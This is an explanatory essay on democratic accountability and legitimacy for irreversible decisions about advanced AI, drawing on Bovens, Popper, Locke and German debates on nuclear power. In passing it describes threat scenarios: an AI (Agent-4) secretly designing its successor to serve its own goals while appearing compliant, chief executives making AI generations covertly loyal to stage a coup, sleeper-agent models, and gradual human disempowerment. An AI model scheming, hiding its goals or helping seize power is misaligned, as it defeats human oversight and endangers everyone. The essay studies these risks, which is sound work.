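# Accountability for AI decisions that cannot be undone

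## What accountability requires and how a decision can destroy it

Accountability means that when one party acts, another can demand an explanation, judge it and make the first bear the consequences. Voters can do this to a government, and courts to a company. Democracies rely on accountability to keep powerful people in check, partly because someone who expects questions and penalties later has a reason to take care now. It requires that the people entitled to judge a decision still exist, and can still act, after the decision has taken effect. Some decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might, if they went wrong, leave nobody able to hold the decision-makers to account.

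### One decision, from choice to outcome

Suppose the leaders of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, decide to let their AI systems design the next generation of systems on their own. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that it had not been achieved and was not inevitable, but might come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Jack Clark on the possibility that each version of Claude, Anthropic's model, could produce the next with no human involved. Scientific American reported that Anthropic also warned this could increase the risk of humans losing control of the technology.

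OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. It also says that people at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and that the company does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. So a fairly small group of people may one day face this choice, quite possibly without knowing how it will turn out.

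A forum is the person or body to whom an actor owes an account, such as an electorate, a court, a parliament or a regulator. On the day of the decision, the ordinary forums are all in place. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, a parliamentary committee can question her, and a regulator can order a halt if the law gives it that power.

Some months later the successor is in training. The forums still exist, but what they can do depends on what they can find out. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, imagines this stage at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, some 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4 do AI research at about fifty times the speed of human thought, while an older model monitors them and understands them less and less. The human staff can barely keep up. The scenario compares their position to that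 of a board of directors overseeing OpenBrain. This is an uncomfortable comparison for accountability, because a board can fire people but sees mostly what management shows it. Leaders questioned at this point would be passing on an account that they could not check themselves.

Correction is still possible, though. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, recalls one ending of the group's scenario, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and shuts it down. A court or a legislature could afterwards ask the leaders why they had let things go so far.

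The leaders can expect to be questioned after every outcome except the worst. If the successor works as its makers hoped, every forum survives and has little to punish. The forums also survive if it does serious but limited harm, and they then have a great deal to punish. In the worst outcome, the successor takes control for itself or gives it to whoever commanded it, and the forums are gone or no longer work.

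### The parts of accountability

The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens needed a narrow concept to establish whether the institutions of the European Union were subject to accountability at all. On his account, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition also fits private companies fairly well, because the actor can be an organization as well as an official, and the forum need not be the body that gave the actor its power, just as courts judge people who never worked for them.

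If any part of accountability is missing, what remains is something weaker. Bovens separates accountability from transparency because publication gives possible forums the information they need but does not ensure that any particular body will examine it. OpenAI argues that developers should have a legal duty to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement, and promises to go on publishing even without one. That promise has some value, but it does not give anyone the right to question the company about what it publishes.

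Two complications in Bovens's scheme matter for AI developers. The first, which he calls the problem of many eyes, is that different forums apply different standards to the same conduct, so a company can satisfy its auditors and still fail in court. The reverse, the problem of many hands, is that outsiders often cannot tell who inside an organization contributed what. Committees make decisions jointly, and members often leave before anyone can see that the decision was bad. A forum can instead hold the whole organization or its head to account, but it then risks punishing the wrong people.

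Answerability is the duty to give information and reasons, whether or not a penalty can follow. A sanction is a penalty for past conduct, such as loss of office, a fine, damages or prison. Scholars have argued over whether answerability alone amounts to accountability. Bovens thinks it does not, because the possibility of sanctions, even if the forum never imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He nevertheless prefers the wider word "consequences", since an ombudsman without formal power to punish can still obtain redress, and bad publicity can end a career. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* similarly divides the relation into reason-giving, then debate and judgement, then consequences. Reason-giving and consequences can each occur without the other, as when leaders answer every question from a committee that has no power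 over them, or a court fines a company that has never explained itself.

Authorization is permission to decide, given beforehand by those entitled to give it. OpenAI is describing authorization when it writes that whether and how to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices". Bovens distinguishes authorization from accountability, which is retrospective. In his account, consultation and participation contribute to a decision but lack justification, judgement and consequences. He admits that the line is thin in practice. Some ministers have to defend their position to a parliamentary committee before they travel to Brussels, and may have to change it. Many actors also adjust their policies because they foresee a forum's disapproval. But this second effect depends on the actor expecting a later judgement, so it disappears when the actor is sure that none will come.

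The people entitled to authorize a decision may not be the only ones entitled to an account of it. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) uses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between agent and forensic accountability. Agent accountability is owed to those who delegated a task or power. Forensic accountability concerns wrongdoing and its victims, whether or not those victims delegated anything. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which researchers found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorize it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A frontier developer could easily end up in the same position, satisfying its board and investors while having no enforceable duty to most of the people a failure would harm.

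### Legitimacy, and what it means to undo a decision

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others. A popular usurper may lack this right even though people believe he has it. An influential formula for democratic legitimacy from the German Federal Constitutional Court requires that political decisions be traceable to the will of the people, and that those who make them answer for them to the people. Andrae (2017) opens *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, his study of democracy and irreversible decisions, with this formula. A decision that destroys its own forum could be authorized, if a parliament or a referendum had approved it, but no one could be held accountable to that forum if it went wrong. Some theorists hold that this alone makes the decision illegitimate, because power is legitimate only if someone can remove or punish its holders.

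Andrae also distinguishes revisable decisions from reversible ones. A rule or decision is *revisable* if a later authority can formally repeal or change it. A decision is *reversible* if later action can undo its effects in the world. Neither property guarantees the other. A parliament can vote to abandon nuclear power, so the policy is revisable, but the existing waste will still need safe storage for about ten thousand years. Conversely, the German constitution makes some of its principles unamendable, which limits revision of the text regardless of conditions in the world.

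Nuclear waste is Andrae's model case of *strict* irreversibility, in which no later effort can undo the effects. He points out that later generations in a society that never built reactors can still build them, but those in a society that did can no longer choose to have no waste, even if they switch to other sources of power. *Practical* irreversibility, in which a return is possible in principle but its cost is prohibitive, is more common. Andrae's examples include currency reforms and the transition from planned to market economies. He sets a high bar for "prohibitive", since a cost counts only if it deters a whole society that would prefer the alternative. By this test, the Palace of the Republic, the former East German parliament building, was still reversible, even though Berlin spent more than 100 million euros on taking it down.

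In the opening case, a legislature that permits AI-designed successors can withdraw the permission the following year, so its law is revisable. But if the successor is by then running on computers that the legislature does not control, the repeal will have little effect beyond changing the law. Kokotajlo's team seems to have drawn this lesson in its later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the plan as a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway self-improvement, followed by a cautious decade in which one aim is to keep the whole transition reversible.

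### Three ways to lose the forum

An accountability gap exists when a decision's outcome has removed or disabled every forum that could have judged and sanctioned the decision. This can happen in three ways, and how complete the gap is depends on which one occurs.

Human extinction is strictly irreversible, and it is the one outcome that leaves a total accountability gap, because it removes victims, judges and culprits together. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trusts Agent-4 to design its own successor, Agent-5, and Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4's aims while appearing to follow the company's specification. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The scenario is structured guesswork, and *AI 2027* says it is very uncertain what goals such systems would have, but even a small probability of extinction matters to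 the argument.

*People survive, but someone has captured their courts and elections.* *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do all of these people's work would end that dependence. One path to a coup in the paper begins with almost the same decision as the opening case. A chief executive, without any other human knowing, directs the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the same loyalty into the next, until armed forces deploy such systems and the systems carry out a coup. Strikes and civil disobedience then lose their force because the new ruler can replace the strikers with AI, and his own supporters too.

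Parts of this have some experimental backing, since researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. The rest is projection and assumes AI far more capable than the best human experts. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try this, and they think countermeasures begun early could reduce the risk to very low levels. The capture of a state is also irreversible only in practice, since regimes sometimes fall and their successors hold trials. The worry is that AI might block the usual ways regimes fall.

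*Institutions survive, but they can no longer undo the effects or reach those responsible.* *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest scenario of this kind. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, much as governments with large oil revenues do. In this scenario, elections continue and politicians still pass the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. Oversight boards still meet but struggle to control the web of systems that carries out policy. The paper calls the resulting loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", which is practical irreversibility in Andrae's terms.

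This can happen without anyone planning it. Each company and government hands over a little more control because its competitors do, and a court that later asked who was responsible would find thousands of choices that looked defensible at the time. This is the problem of many hands on a very large scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that voters may be unable to reverse the process in time even if they keep their formal powers. Economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another, so an attempt to fix the problem in one area tends to rely on another area that is itself weakening. The argument is based on incentives, and nobody has yet observed the whole process. Time alone can also put decision-makers beyond the reach of those they affect. Andrae cites the political scientist Claus Offe's remark that the living can feel untouched by the sanctions and moral reproach of people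 not yet born.

In an accountability gap, everyone may know who was to blame, but no forum is left that can act on that knowledge. This differs from a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and no human is clearly to blame.

### When a penalty can deter

How much does the loss of the forum weaken the pressure on the person deciding? A simple model gives a rough answer. Let B be what the decision-maker gains by going ahead, p the chance of the bad outcome, q the chance that a forum survives that outcome and can act, and S the size of the penalty. Someone who cares only about gains and penalties will hold back only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

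p × q × S > B

Suppose the leaders of a developer stand to gain 2 billion dollars, and the chance of a bad outcome, p, is 5 per cent. If the bad outcome is an ordinary industrial disaster, courts will very probably survive it and find the culprits, so suppose the chance of that, q, is 0.8. Then p times q is 0.04, and the penalty, S, must exceed 50 billion dollars to outweigh the gain. If the bad outcome would instead disable courts in 99 cases out of 100, q falls to 0.01 and the penalty must exceed 4 trillion dollars. If q is zero, no penalty is large enough, because the expected penalty, p times q times S, is always zero.

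Deterrence fails well before q reaches zero, because real penalties are limited. A party is judgment-proof when the harm it causes exceeds what it owns or what a court can collect. Most companies become judgment-proof long before the required penalty reaches trillions, which is one reason some lawyers want to impose penalties before the outcome.

In the formula, q is the chance that courts or other forums still function *given that the bad outcome has happened*, which is easy to get wrong by judging from how well courts work today. A forum's record with near misses (incidents that did limited harm but came from the same kind of conduct that could have caused a catastrophe) provides little evidence about this, because q is close to one after a near miss. The value of p is the decision-maker's own estimate of the chance of disaster, so a leader who sincerely puts it at one in ten thousand will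 disregard penalties that would stop a more worried colleague.

The model also leaves out the leaders' own stake in the result. If everyone dies, the leaders die too, which most people would want to avoid. This restrains them, but it is not accountability, because nobody demands their reasons or judges them. The restraint is also too weak for the size of the harm, because the leaders weigh the loss of their own lives against their own gain and count the other eight billion lives only as far as they care about them. Even this restraint is largely absent in a seizure of power, because the person who seizes power wants the outcome that is a catastrophe for everyone else and need fear punishment only if the attempt fails.

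## The view that power is legitimate only if its holders can be removed or punished

When nobody can punish a leader afterwards, the leader has less reason to take care. A long tradition in political thought supports the stronger conclusion that nobody has a right to hold power that others cannot take back. If that is correct, a decision that could destroy every forum is illegitimate, even if the person who makes it is wise and the decision turns out well.

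### Power held on trust

The tradition usually starts with the English philosopher John Locke, whose *Second Treatise on Government* (1690) treats government as a trustee. The people give it power to serve them, and if it abuses that trust, they may take the power back and give it to others. Locke calls the legislature supreme but denies that it has arbitrary power over people's lives and fortunes, since it holds only the power that the members of society gave up to it. His theory allowed the people to remove a government by force, and it helped to justify the American Revolution.

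James Madison's *Federalist 57* (1788), an essay arguing for the new American constitution, gives several reasons to expect members of the House of Representatives to stay loyal to the people, including their pride and their hopes of advancement, but calls all of these "very insufficient without the restraint of frequent elections". Elections make members think ahead to the day when their power ends and voters review how they used it. His *Federalist 51* describes dependence on the people as the primary control on government, but adds that experience has shown the need for "auxiliary precautions", such as setting rival interests against each other.

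The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished democracy from tyranny by whether people could remove their rulers. Popper (1988) asks how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence, and complains that political theorists since Plato have instead asked who should rule. He considers dismissal by majority vote the best procedure found so far, though he doesn't claim that majorities are usually right. He would probably have objected to calling this a theory of legitimacy, because he thought the principle of legitimacy "vicious". Emperors had claimed the right to rule from their armies, kings from God and Cromwell's dictatorship from the people. The view discussed here makes Popper's test a condition of the right to rule.

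Locke, Madison and Popper had in mind a government and its own people, whereas a frontier developer's decision could harm people in every country. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, extend the idea across borders. Like Bovens, they treat the possibility of sanctions as part of accountability. They think that in a democratic era, governance above the level of the state is legitimate only if it has institutions that provide accountability. They do not require elections, and give the International Criminal Court as an example of accountability without public participation.

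### Incentives, domination and correction

These writers rely on three different arguments, which are worth separating because they fail under different conditions.

The most familiar argument for this view is about incentives. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, a 1987 essay in Der Spiegel, Popper writes that a government has a strong incentive to keep people content if they can throw it out, and loses this incentive if it knows they can't easily do so. Grant and Keohane make the same point about sanctions in general, which always come after the fact but may deter abuse if power holders expect them.

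The incentive argument is a claim about cause and effect, so it depends on evidence about whether leaders respond to the prospect of punishment. Even leaders who do respond may keep voters content without keeping people safe, particularly when voters can't see a danger or when most of it falls on foreigners. For example, a government facing an election in a year might push its AI companies to go faster. And if some leaders would behave well without the prospect of punishment, the argument gives no reason to call their power illegitimate.

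The domination argument covers those leaders too. Its best-known modern defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if this never happens, as with the slave of a kind master. For Pettit, public power avoids domination when the people subject to it can effectively contest what it does, even if they don't agree to every decision. Popper similarly argues that even a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility, and with it their human rights and duties. By this standard, a developer's leaders who gamble with everyone's lives have wronged people even if the gamble succeeds.

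The domination argument less clearly requires punishment. Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, compares officials with an estate agent who acts for a client. The agent owes the client an explanation because the business is hers, even if she trusts him completely and has no thought of dismissing him. Officials likewise owe the people an account of "even their wisest and most impeccable behaviour". This is a case for answerability, with a power of dismissal in reserve. Waldron points out that it also counts somewhat against Locke's image of a trust, because the beneficiary of a trust is mostly passive and can challenge the trustee only on limited grounds set by the person who created the trust. A client can ask for an account whenever she likes and judge it by her own standards.

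The correction argument starts from the fact that everyone, including voters, makes mistakes. A society that can dismiss its government can try a different one. Popper adds that the losers learn too, since a party usually changes radically after a disastrous defeat. This is one reason he preferred two large parties to coalitions. In a coalition, each party can say that its partners forced the decision on it, and voters gradually stop holding anyone responsible.

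Removing a bad ruler takes time and prevents only the harm he would have done afterwards. An election every four years is a good safeguard if a country can survive four years of mistakes. Popper asked how to stop a bad ruler from causing too much harm. Dismissal is a reasonable answer for most of what governments do, but a poor one if the worst harm follows from one decision.

### When the office-holder can go but the outcome stays

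A government might permit an AI system whose effects nobody can undo, while courts and elections carry on as before. Voters could then remove the ministers responsible, but the effects would remain, just as nuclear waste remains after the ministers who allowed it are voted out.

The incentive argument still holds fairly well here, because ministers still have something to lose. The permanence of the outcome may even make them more careful, since they can't quietly repair a mistake before the next election. The argument's main weakness is that the harm may take thirty years to appear, and by then most of the people who made the decision will have retired or died.

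The correction argument loses most of its force when a decision cannot be undone. Voters can choose ministers who will handle the next such decision better, and parties can learn from the disaster, but neither helps if a society makes that kind of decision only once.

How much of the domination argument still holds depends on when people could object. If they could have challenged and stopped the plan in court or in parliament before it took effect, they were never simply at the government's mercy. If they could complain only afterwards, they now have control over the ministers but never had any over the outcome, which is what matters to them. The problem is worse if the lasting outcome is itself a form of power, such as an AI system that nobody can switch off, because people remain subject to it after dismissing the ministers and cannot contest it.

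If the outcome also eliminates the forum, the benefits of being able to remove power holders are all lost, because nobody can impose a penalty, contest the power or choose a replacement. A defender of the view can therefore apply it to an accountability gap without first deciding which argument for it is best.

### From the premise to a prohibition

The case against taking such decisions runs as follows:

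1. Power over other people is legitimate only if some forum can afterwards judge its holder and impose a sanction.
2. Some decisions about advanced AI carry a serious chance of an outcome that leaves no such forum.
3. In that outcome, nobody could judge or sanction whoever took the decision.
4. So the power to take the decision is illegitimate.
5. The outcome would remove the forum whoever had decided, so no company, parliament or alliance of states may take the decision.

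Step 5 turns a complaint about who decides into a prohibition. Popper accepts something close to it in one case, since he holds that no majority, however large, should have the right to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government. (Whether a majority may bind later majorities at all is a separate dispute.)

One could object to step 4 that if the gamble succeeds, the forums survive and can question the leaders as much as they like, so the bad outcome shouldn't decide whether the leaders had the right to take the gamble. The defender can answer that leaders must have that right when they make the decision, before anyone knows the outcome, because otherwise it would depend on luck. Similarly, a trustee who bets the whole fund on a horse has breached the trust even if the horse wins.

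The words "serious chance" in step 2 are harder to defend. Almost any large decision could, through some unlikely chain of events, lead to the collapse of government. Without a threshold of probability, the argument would rule out running a high-security virus laboratory or sending nuclear-armed submarines to sea. Some people would accept that, but most defenders of elections and courts have never argued for it. The tradition offers no obvious way to set the threshold, so people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe will disagree about which decisions the argument covers, even if they accept all its principles.

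Another difficulty is that refusing to go ahead is also a decision. If a careful developer stops and a reckless one continues, the forums may be lost anyway. The defender can correctly reply that the prohibition applies to the reckless developer too, and that there would be no gap if everyone obeyed it. But this reply doesn't help the careful developer decide what to do when others disobey.

### Judges, last-term presidents and governments at war

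Critics of the argument mostly attack step 1, because it implies that a good deal of ordinary government is illegitimate. American federal judges hold office for life, and voters can't dismiss them for an unpopular ruling. As Grant and Keohane point out, a judge's duties include resisting the will of the people who gave her power when it would bend the law. A president in his last permitted term will never face the voters again, and whether such presidents behave worse is an empirical question. A government at war orders people to their deaths, which no later vote can undo, and if it loses badly enough, there may be no parliament left to question it. Most people think that all of these office-holders have the right to make such decisions, and if they do, step 1 is false.

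Defenders reply that each of these office-holders works within a system where others can still be removed. A legislature can rewrite the law that a judge has interpreted, and voters can replace the legislature. Congress can impeach a president in his last term, and his successor can reverse many of his policies. A parliament can replace the government during a war. Waldron describes political accountability as layered and mediated, so an official need not answer directly to the voters.

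This reply in effect amends step 1 to say that power is legitimate only if its holder acts within a system in which *others*, whom people can remove, are able to judge the result and limit the damage. The amended principle is more plausible, and it distinguishes the judge from the AI developer. The judge's lack of accountability is tolerable because the rest of the system survives her ruling. A decision that could create an accountability gap puts the whole system at risk, including the parts that would normally make up for one unaccountable person. But the amended principle covers fewer cases, since an irreversible decision is no longer illegitimate merely because the person who made it has escaped punishment.

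The reply works less well for war. A cabinet that resists an invader when it could have surrendered risks every forum to which it owes an account, because the invader may abolish the parliament, the courts and the elections if it wins. Defenders can say that the invader created the danger and that surrender would have ended self-government too. But this implies that a government may sometimes risk its forums to save them. The leaders of an AI project could then claim the same excuse, that they must build a dangerous system first because a hostile rival would use one to end free government everywhere.

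That claim may be false, and the people who make it will often have other reasons for wanting to go ahead. Still, anyone applying the amended principle has to look at the facts before dismissing it. The argument seems to justify prohibiting a decision only when making it is less safe for the forums than not making it. That might still rule out many AI decisions, but somebody has to judge which ones.

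### Voters answer to no one

Moving the decision from a leader to a referendum would not make it accountable, because voters are not accountable either. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026), an article on "reflexive accountability" in the journal Political Theory, describes the formal unaccountability of ordinary citizens as part of what makes rule democratic. This unaccountability existed in classical Athens, and modern democracies keep it in a modified form.

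Athens had an extensive network of institutions for holding people accountable, but it exempted citizens who voted in the Assembly or sat on juries without speaking. *The Idiōtēs and the Tyrant* (2014) discusses several possible justifications for this exemption, including that the people were sovereign. Its main emphasis is on another, that each private citizen was too weak to need the controls that applied to more powerful people. This justification fits an individual voter in a modern referendum well enough, but it doesn't fit the electorate as a whole, which might have more power over the future than any ruler has ever had if it votes on an irreversible decision.

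Some theorists conclude that referendums are a mistake because lawmakers should be accountable, but referendum voters make law and nobody can punish them for voting carelessly, largely because the ballot is secret. *The Accountability Objection to Popular Vote Processes* sets out this argument and rejects its conclusion for two reasons. First, voters in elections are just as unaccountable, so the objection would count against elections too. Second, ordinary voters, unlike representatives, do not exercise power on behalf of others in the way that creates a duty to answer for it.

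The defence is fairly convincing for a national vote on, say, pensions. It is less convincing when one country's voters would be exposing everyone else to the risk, because foreigners and people not yet born would live with a result they had no part in choosing. The voters would certainly be exercising power over these people, even if they were not representing them.

Officials also have a role in referendums. *The Accountability Objection to Popular Vote Processes* points out that elected politicians usually shape the options beforehand and work out how to carry out the result. Voters can also punish them through the vote itself. In 2016, the Italian prime minister, Matteo Renzi, promised to resign if voters rejected his constitutional reform, and he resigned when they did. So a referendum on AI could leave identifiable politicians responsible for the question and for what followed. After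 the worst outcome, though, no electorate would be able to dismiss them, so the referendum would not have reduced the accountability gap.

Voters are also a problem for step 1 in its original form. If A answers to B and B answers to C, the chain has to stop somewhere, and in a democracy it stops with voters, who answer to nobody. A defender has to allow at least this exception, probably by arguing that voters are the people the decision affects. That argument is weakest for decisions that affect the whole world.

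The Athenians had a partial remedy. According to *As If They Could Be Brought to Account*, they expected citizens to justify their votes to an imagined authority. This habit works before the vote, when an irreversible decision most needs scrutiny. But it depends on the voters' consciences, and an imagined authority can't penalize anyone.

### Companies that nobody can vote out

In 2026 people have raised this kind of objection against AI companies. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". In a column for The Indian Express about his resignation, Sharma and Monalisa contrast the companies with governments, which citizens can vote out and whose laws they can challenge. Frontier developers, they say, make many of their most important decisions inside organizations that citizens can't see into and have little or no power to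 influence. Sharma and Monalisa ask who can require a pause, and why the answer should depend mainly on firms that stand to gain from moving first. They also point out that the race gives every company an excuse, since each can think itself responsible while pointing to a competitor that will not slow down.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the complaint in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, arguing that large technology companies now do things that used to belong to states or civic society, such as setting norms of public communication and deciding who gets access to jobs and credit. The companies do this largely without a democratic mandate, and they aren't accountable in anything like the way public institutions are. Engin and colleagues regard the state as the only existing institution that can combine a democratic mandate, constitutional accountability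 and legal continuity. They also argue that a human must remain answerable for some decisions, however capable AI becomes.

Grant and Keohane's older analysis helps explain why companies are a difficult case. Nobody representing the world's population authorized a multinational firm to act. Its shareholders can dismiss the managers, but have little reason to object to conduct that benefits the firm but harms outsiders. The state that charters the firm can supervise it, and courts can apply the law. Beyond its home country, the pressure comes mostly from customers, investors and damage to its reputation. This pressure can work, as when campaigners against sweatshops targeted Nike, but it works best on firms with a brand to protect and depends on which abuses attract attention.

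There is also no body that could vote on behalf of everyone affected. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough to give someone a say, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization. They conclude that there is no global public that could do what a national electorate does. Moving AI development from companies to a powerful state would therefore help that state's citizens much more than anyone else. When the United States attacked Iraq in 2003, foreign governments tried to deny the attack legitimacy, but Grant and Keohane judge that the United States was largely immune from sanctions.

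The contrast between governments and companies is real but easy to exaggerate. Companies face courts, regulators, auditors, journalists and whistleblowers, which Lechterman lists among the ordinary mechanisms of accountability, and governments can escape removal. In *Answering to Us*, Ly (2026) argues that citizens must be able to hold officials accountable during their terms as well as at elections, because elected authoritarians take away the rights and institutions that make accountability possible.

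In an accountability gap the contrast disappears, because nobody can vote out a government once elections have stopped working. Public control would make a difference earlier, when ministers would have to defend the plan in parliament and voters could dismiss them after a near miss. These are good reasons for wanting a government to make such decisions instead of the companies, and they draw on the arguments about incentives and domination. Under the five-step argument, however, the government would not be allowed to go ahead either. People who object that nobody elected the AI companies are asking for a different decision-maker, and would need a further argument to show that an elected one may take the risk.

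## The view that no majority may make a decision later majorities cannot revise

Some democratic theorists hold that a majority has the right to decide for everyone only if a later majority can decide differently. On this view, an elected government has no right to take an irreversible step, even if it has a large majority behind it and voters can easily dismiss the ministers responsible.

This view and the demand for removable leaders often rule out the same decisions, but not always. A dictator whom nobody can remove fails Popper's test even if his successor could easily cancel every decree, so that none of them binds later majorities. A parliament that faces an election next spring is accountable enough, but this view still gives grounds to object if the parliament approves a reactor whose waste will need guarding for thousands of years.

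The view also handles referendums better than a theory that makes legitimacy depend on answering to someone, because voters answer to nobody. A limit on what a majority may decide applies to voters as well as ministers, whether or not anyone can punish them for breaking it.

### Why losers accept the result

Suppose a vote on energy policy goes 55 to 45. The losers think the policy is wrong and perhaps dangerous, but they have a good reason to put up with it because they may win next time and change it. Bangert (2020), in *Democratic majority principle in trouble?*, takes this reason from the philosopher John Rawls and adds that it weakens when today's actions irreversibly limit what anyone can do later. An environmental minority may well become a majority in twenty years, but by then it may have much less left to decide.

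If the losing side has a 40 per cent chance of winning each election, it will wait two and a half elections on average to win one, or ten years if parliaments last four years. That is a long time to live under a bad policy, but the losers can reverse it once they win. If nobody can undo the policy, they can win an election and form a government but still be unable to change it.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote in 1991 that the essential feature of democracy is that "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae points out that this is meaningful only if decisions are both revisable and reversible. A right to repeal a law whose effects are permanent would give the losers little reason to wait.

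People have reasons to obey a majority besides the prospect of winning later. Hohnerlein's *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* traces simple majority rule to the equality of citizens, since it gives each person's vote the same weight. Someone who obeys because the vote was fair could also accept a permanent result. So the argument about losers shows that they have less reason to obey an irreversible decision, but it doesn't show that they have none.

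Defenders of the view usually base the rest of their argument on the passage of time. Thomas Jefferson thought every generation must be free to make its own laws. Andrae imagines a vote that includes everyone living and everyone yet to be born. The real electorate is only a small part of this imagined one, so even a fair vote among the living leaves out most of the people who will have to live with an irreversible result.

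### Nuclear power and missiles in West Germany

West Germans argued about this with unusual intensity in the early 1980s. Opponents of nuclear power had been fighting over reactor sites for years, although the main parties in parliament supported the technology. In November 1983, after some of the largest demonstrations in the country's history, the Bundestag approved the stationing of new American nuclear missiles. Protesters blocked the missile base at Mutlangen. Many claimed a right to disobey a majority that they believed was risking their survival.

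*An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"; Guggenberger and Offe, 1984) collected essays on whether a majority could still bind the minority when later majorities could not revise its decision. According to Zürn (2013), in *„Critical Citizens“ oder „Critical Decisions“*, Guggenberger and Offe discussed the limits of majority decisions mainly in terms of irreversibility. The core argument concerned those who lost the vote.

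Offe (2003), in *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, gives a more general account of how institutions can lose authority. Every political institution's justification includes assumptions about the society it operates in and what it achieves there. If someone shows that these assumptions are false, the institution's claim to bind people weakens. Under majority rule, the Bundestag can follow its procedures perfectly and still lose authority over the minority when it makes an irreversible decision, because the procedures were justified on the assumption that the next Bundestag could reverse its decisions.

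In the same volume, Spaemann (1984) considers those who suffer the consequences. His essay, *Technische Eingriffe in die Natur als Problem der politischen Ethik*, begins with the question of which side effects of an action other people can reasonably be expected to bear. He then turns to nuclear fission and genetic manipulation, and to the state's responsibility for what may follow from them. The question of side effects arises even if the minority never wins an election, and it covers people who had no vote. Zürn later gave the example of an American majority that decides not to cut carbon emissions, after which it would be absurd to tell Pacific islanders who have lost their homes for ever to wait for the next election.

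Offe counted military and armaments decisions as irreversible, much like nuclear waste. But stationing the missiles turned out to be reversible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap them, and they were gone from Germany by 1991. The nuclear war that the protesters feared would have been irreversible, but it was only a risk, unlike the waste that reactors were certain to produce. Anyone proposing a rule against irreversible decisions therefore has to decide whether it covers mere risks. A decision to build a dangerous AI system is more like the decision to station missiles than the decision to run reactors.

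Bangert recalls that the philosopher Hans Jonas, writing in 1979, doubted that majorities would ever impose on themselves what the future required, and considered the advantages of a well-informed and benevolent tyranny. Bangert rejects the idea because agreeing that we owe something to the future settles very little about what to do. Economists and ecologists disagree, for instance, about whether more machines and knowledge can make up for less nature. A tyrant would have to choose between such positions with nobody to correct him, and his errors could leave people worse off than a majority's would.

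### The Kalkar ruling

The German Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on a closely related case a few years earlier, in its Kalkar decision of 8 August 1978. A farmer had challenged the permit for a fast-breeder reactor under construction near his home at Kalkar, close to the Dutch border. Such a reactor turns uranium into plutonium and can produce more fuel than it uses. The administrative court hearing his case doubted that the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional, because it thought a technology with such far-reaching consequences required a specific decision by parliament, and parliament had never made one about breeders. It referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

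The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It agreed that parliament must make the basic decision for or against nuclear energy, because the decision affects citizens' lives so deeply, but found that parliament had already done so in the Act. Where the facts are uncertain, it said, the legislature and the government bear political responsibility, and judges should not substitute their own estimates for theirs. But parliament might have a constitutional duty to reconsider if later developments undermined the basis of its decision.

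The judges also addressed residual risk, the danger that remains after all the precautions that the state of science and technology requires. They said that requiring a law to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would rule out almost any official approval of technology. The standard had to be "practical reason", which requires serious damage to be practically impossible. They said that any uncertainty beyond that point comes from the limits of human knowledge, and that all citizens have to bear it.

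The court's reasoning comes close to rejecting the view, at least in the form that forbids any risk of an irreversible outcome. The court asked that the right body make the decision, base it on a sensible estimate of the danger, and remain open to reconsidering it. Reconsideration worked at Kalkar because the reactor, though finished in the 1980s, had never gone into operation when the federal government gave it up in 1991. The money spent on it was lost, but it left no spent fuel.

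This outcome was possible at Kalkar because years passed between the permit and the first irreversible step, and the authorities required further permits in between. A duty to reconsider is much less useful if the permission and the irreversible step come close together, or if nobody can tell afterwards which step was irreversible. It is useless if the danger removes the parliament that was supposed to reconsider.

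### Reversibility as a matter of degree

Andrae defends two theses that are more cautious than a prohibition on irreversible decisions. One is that political decisions tend to be more rational if their consequences have to be reversible. He means both that the results are better and that people reach them in a better way, for instance by staying aware that they may be wrong. The other is that a majority decision is more democratic if its consequences are reversible.

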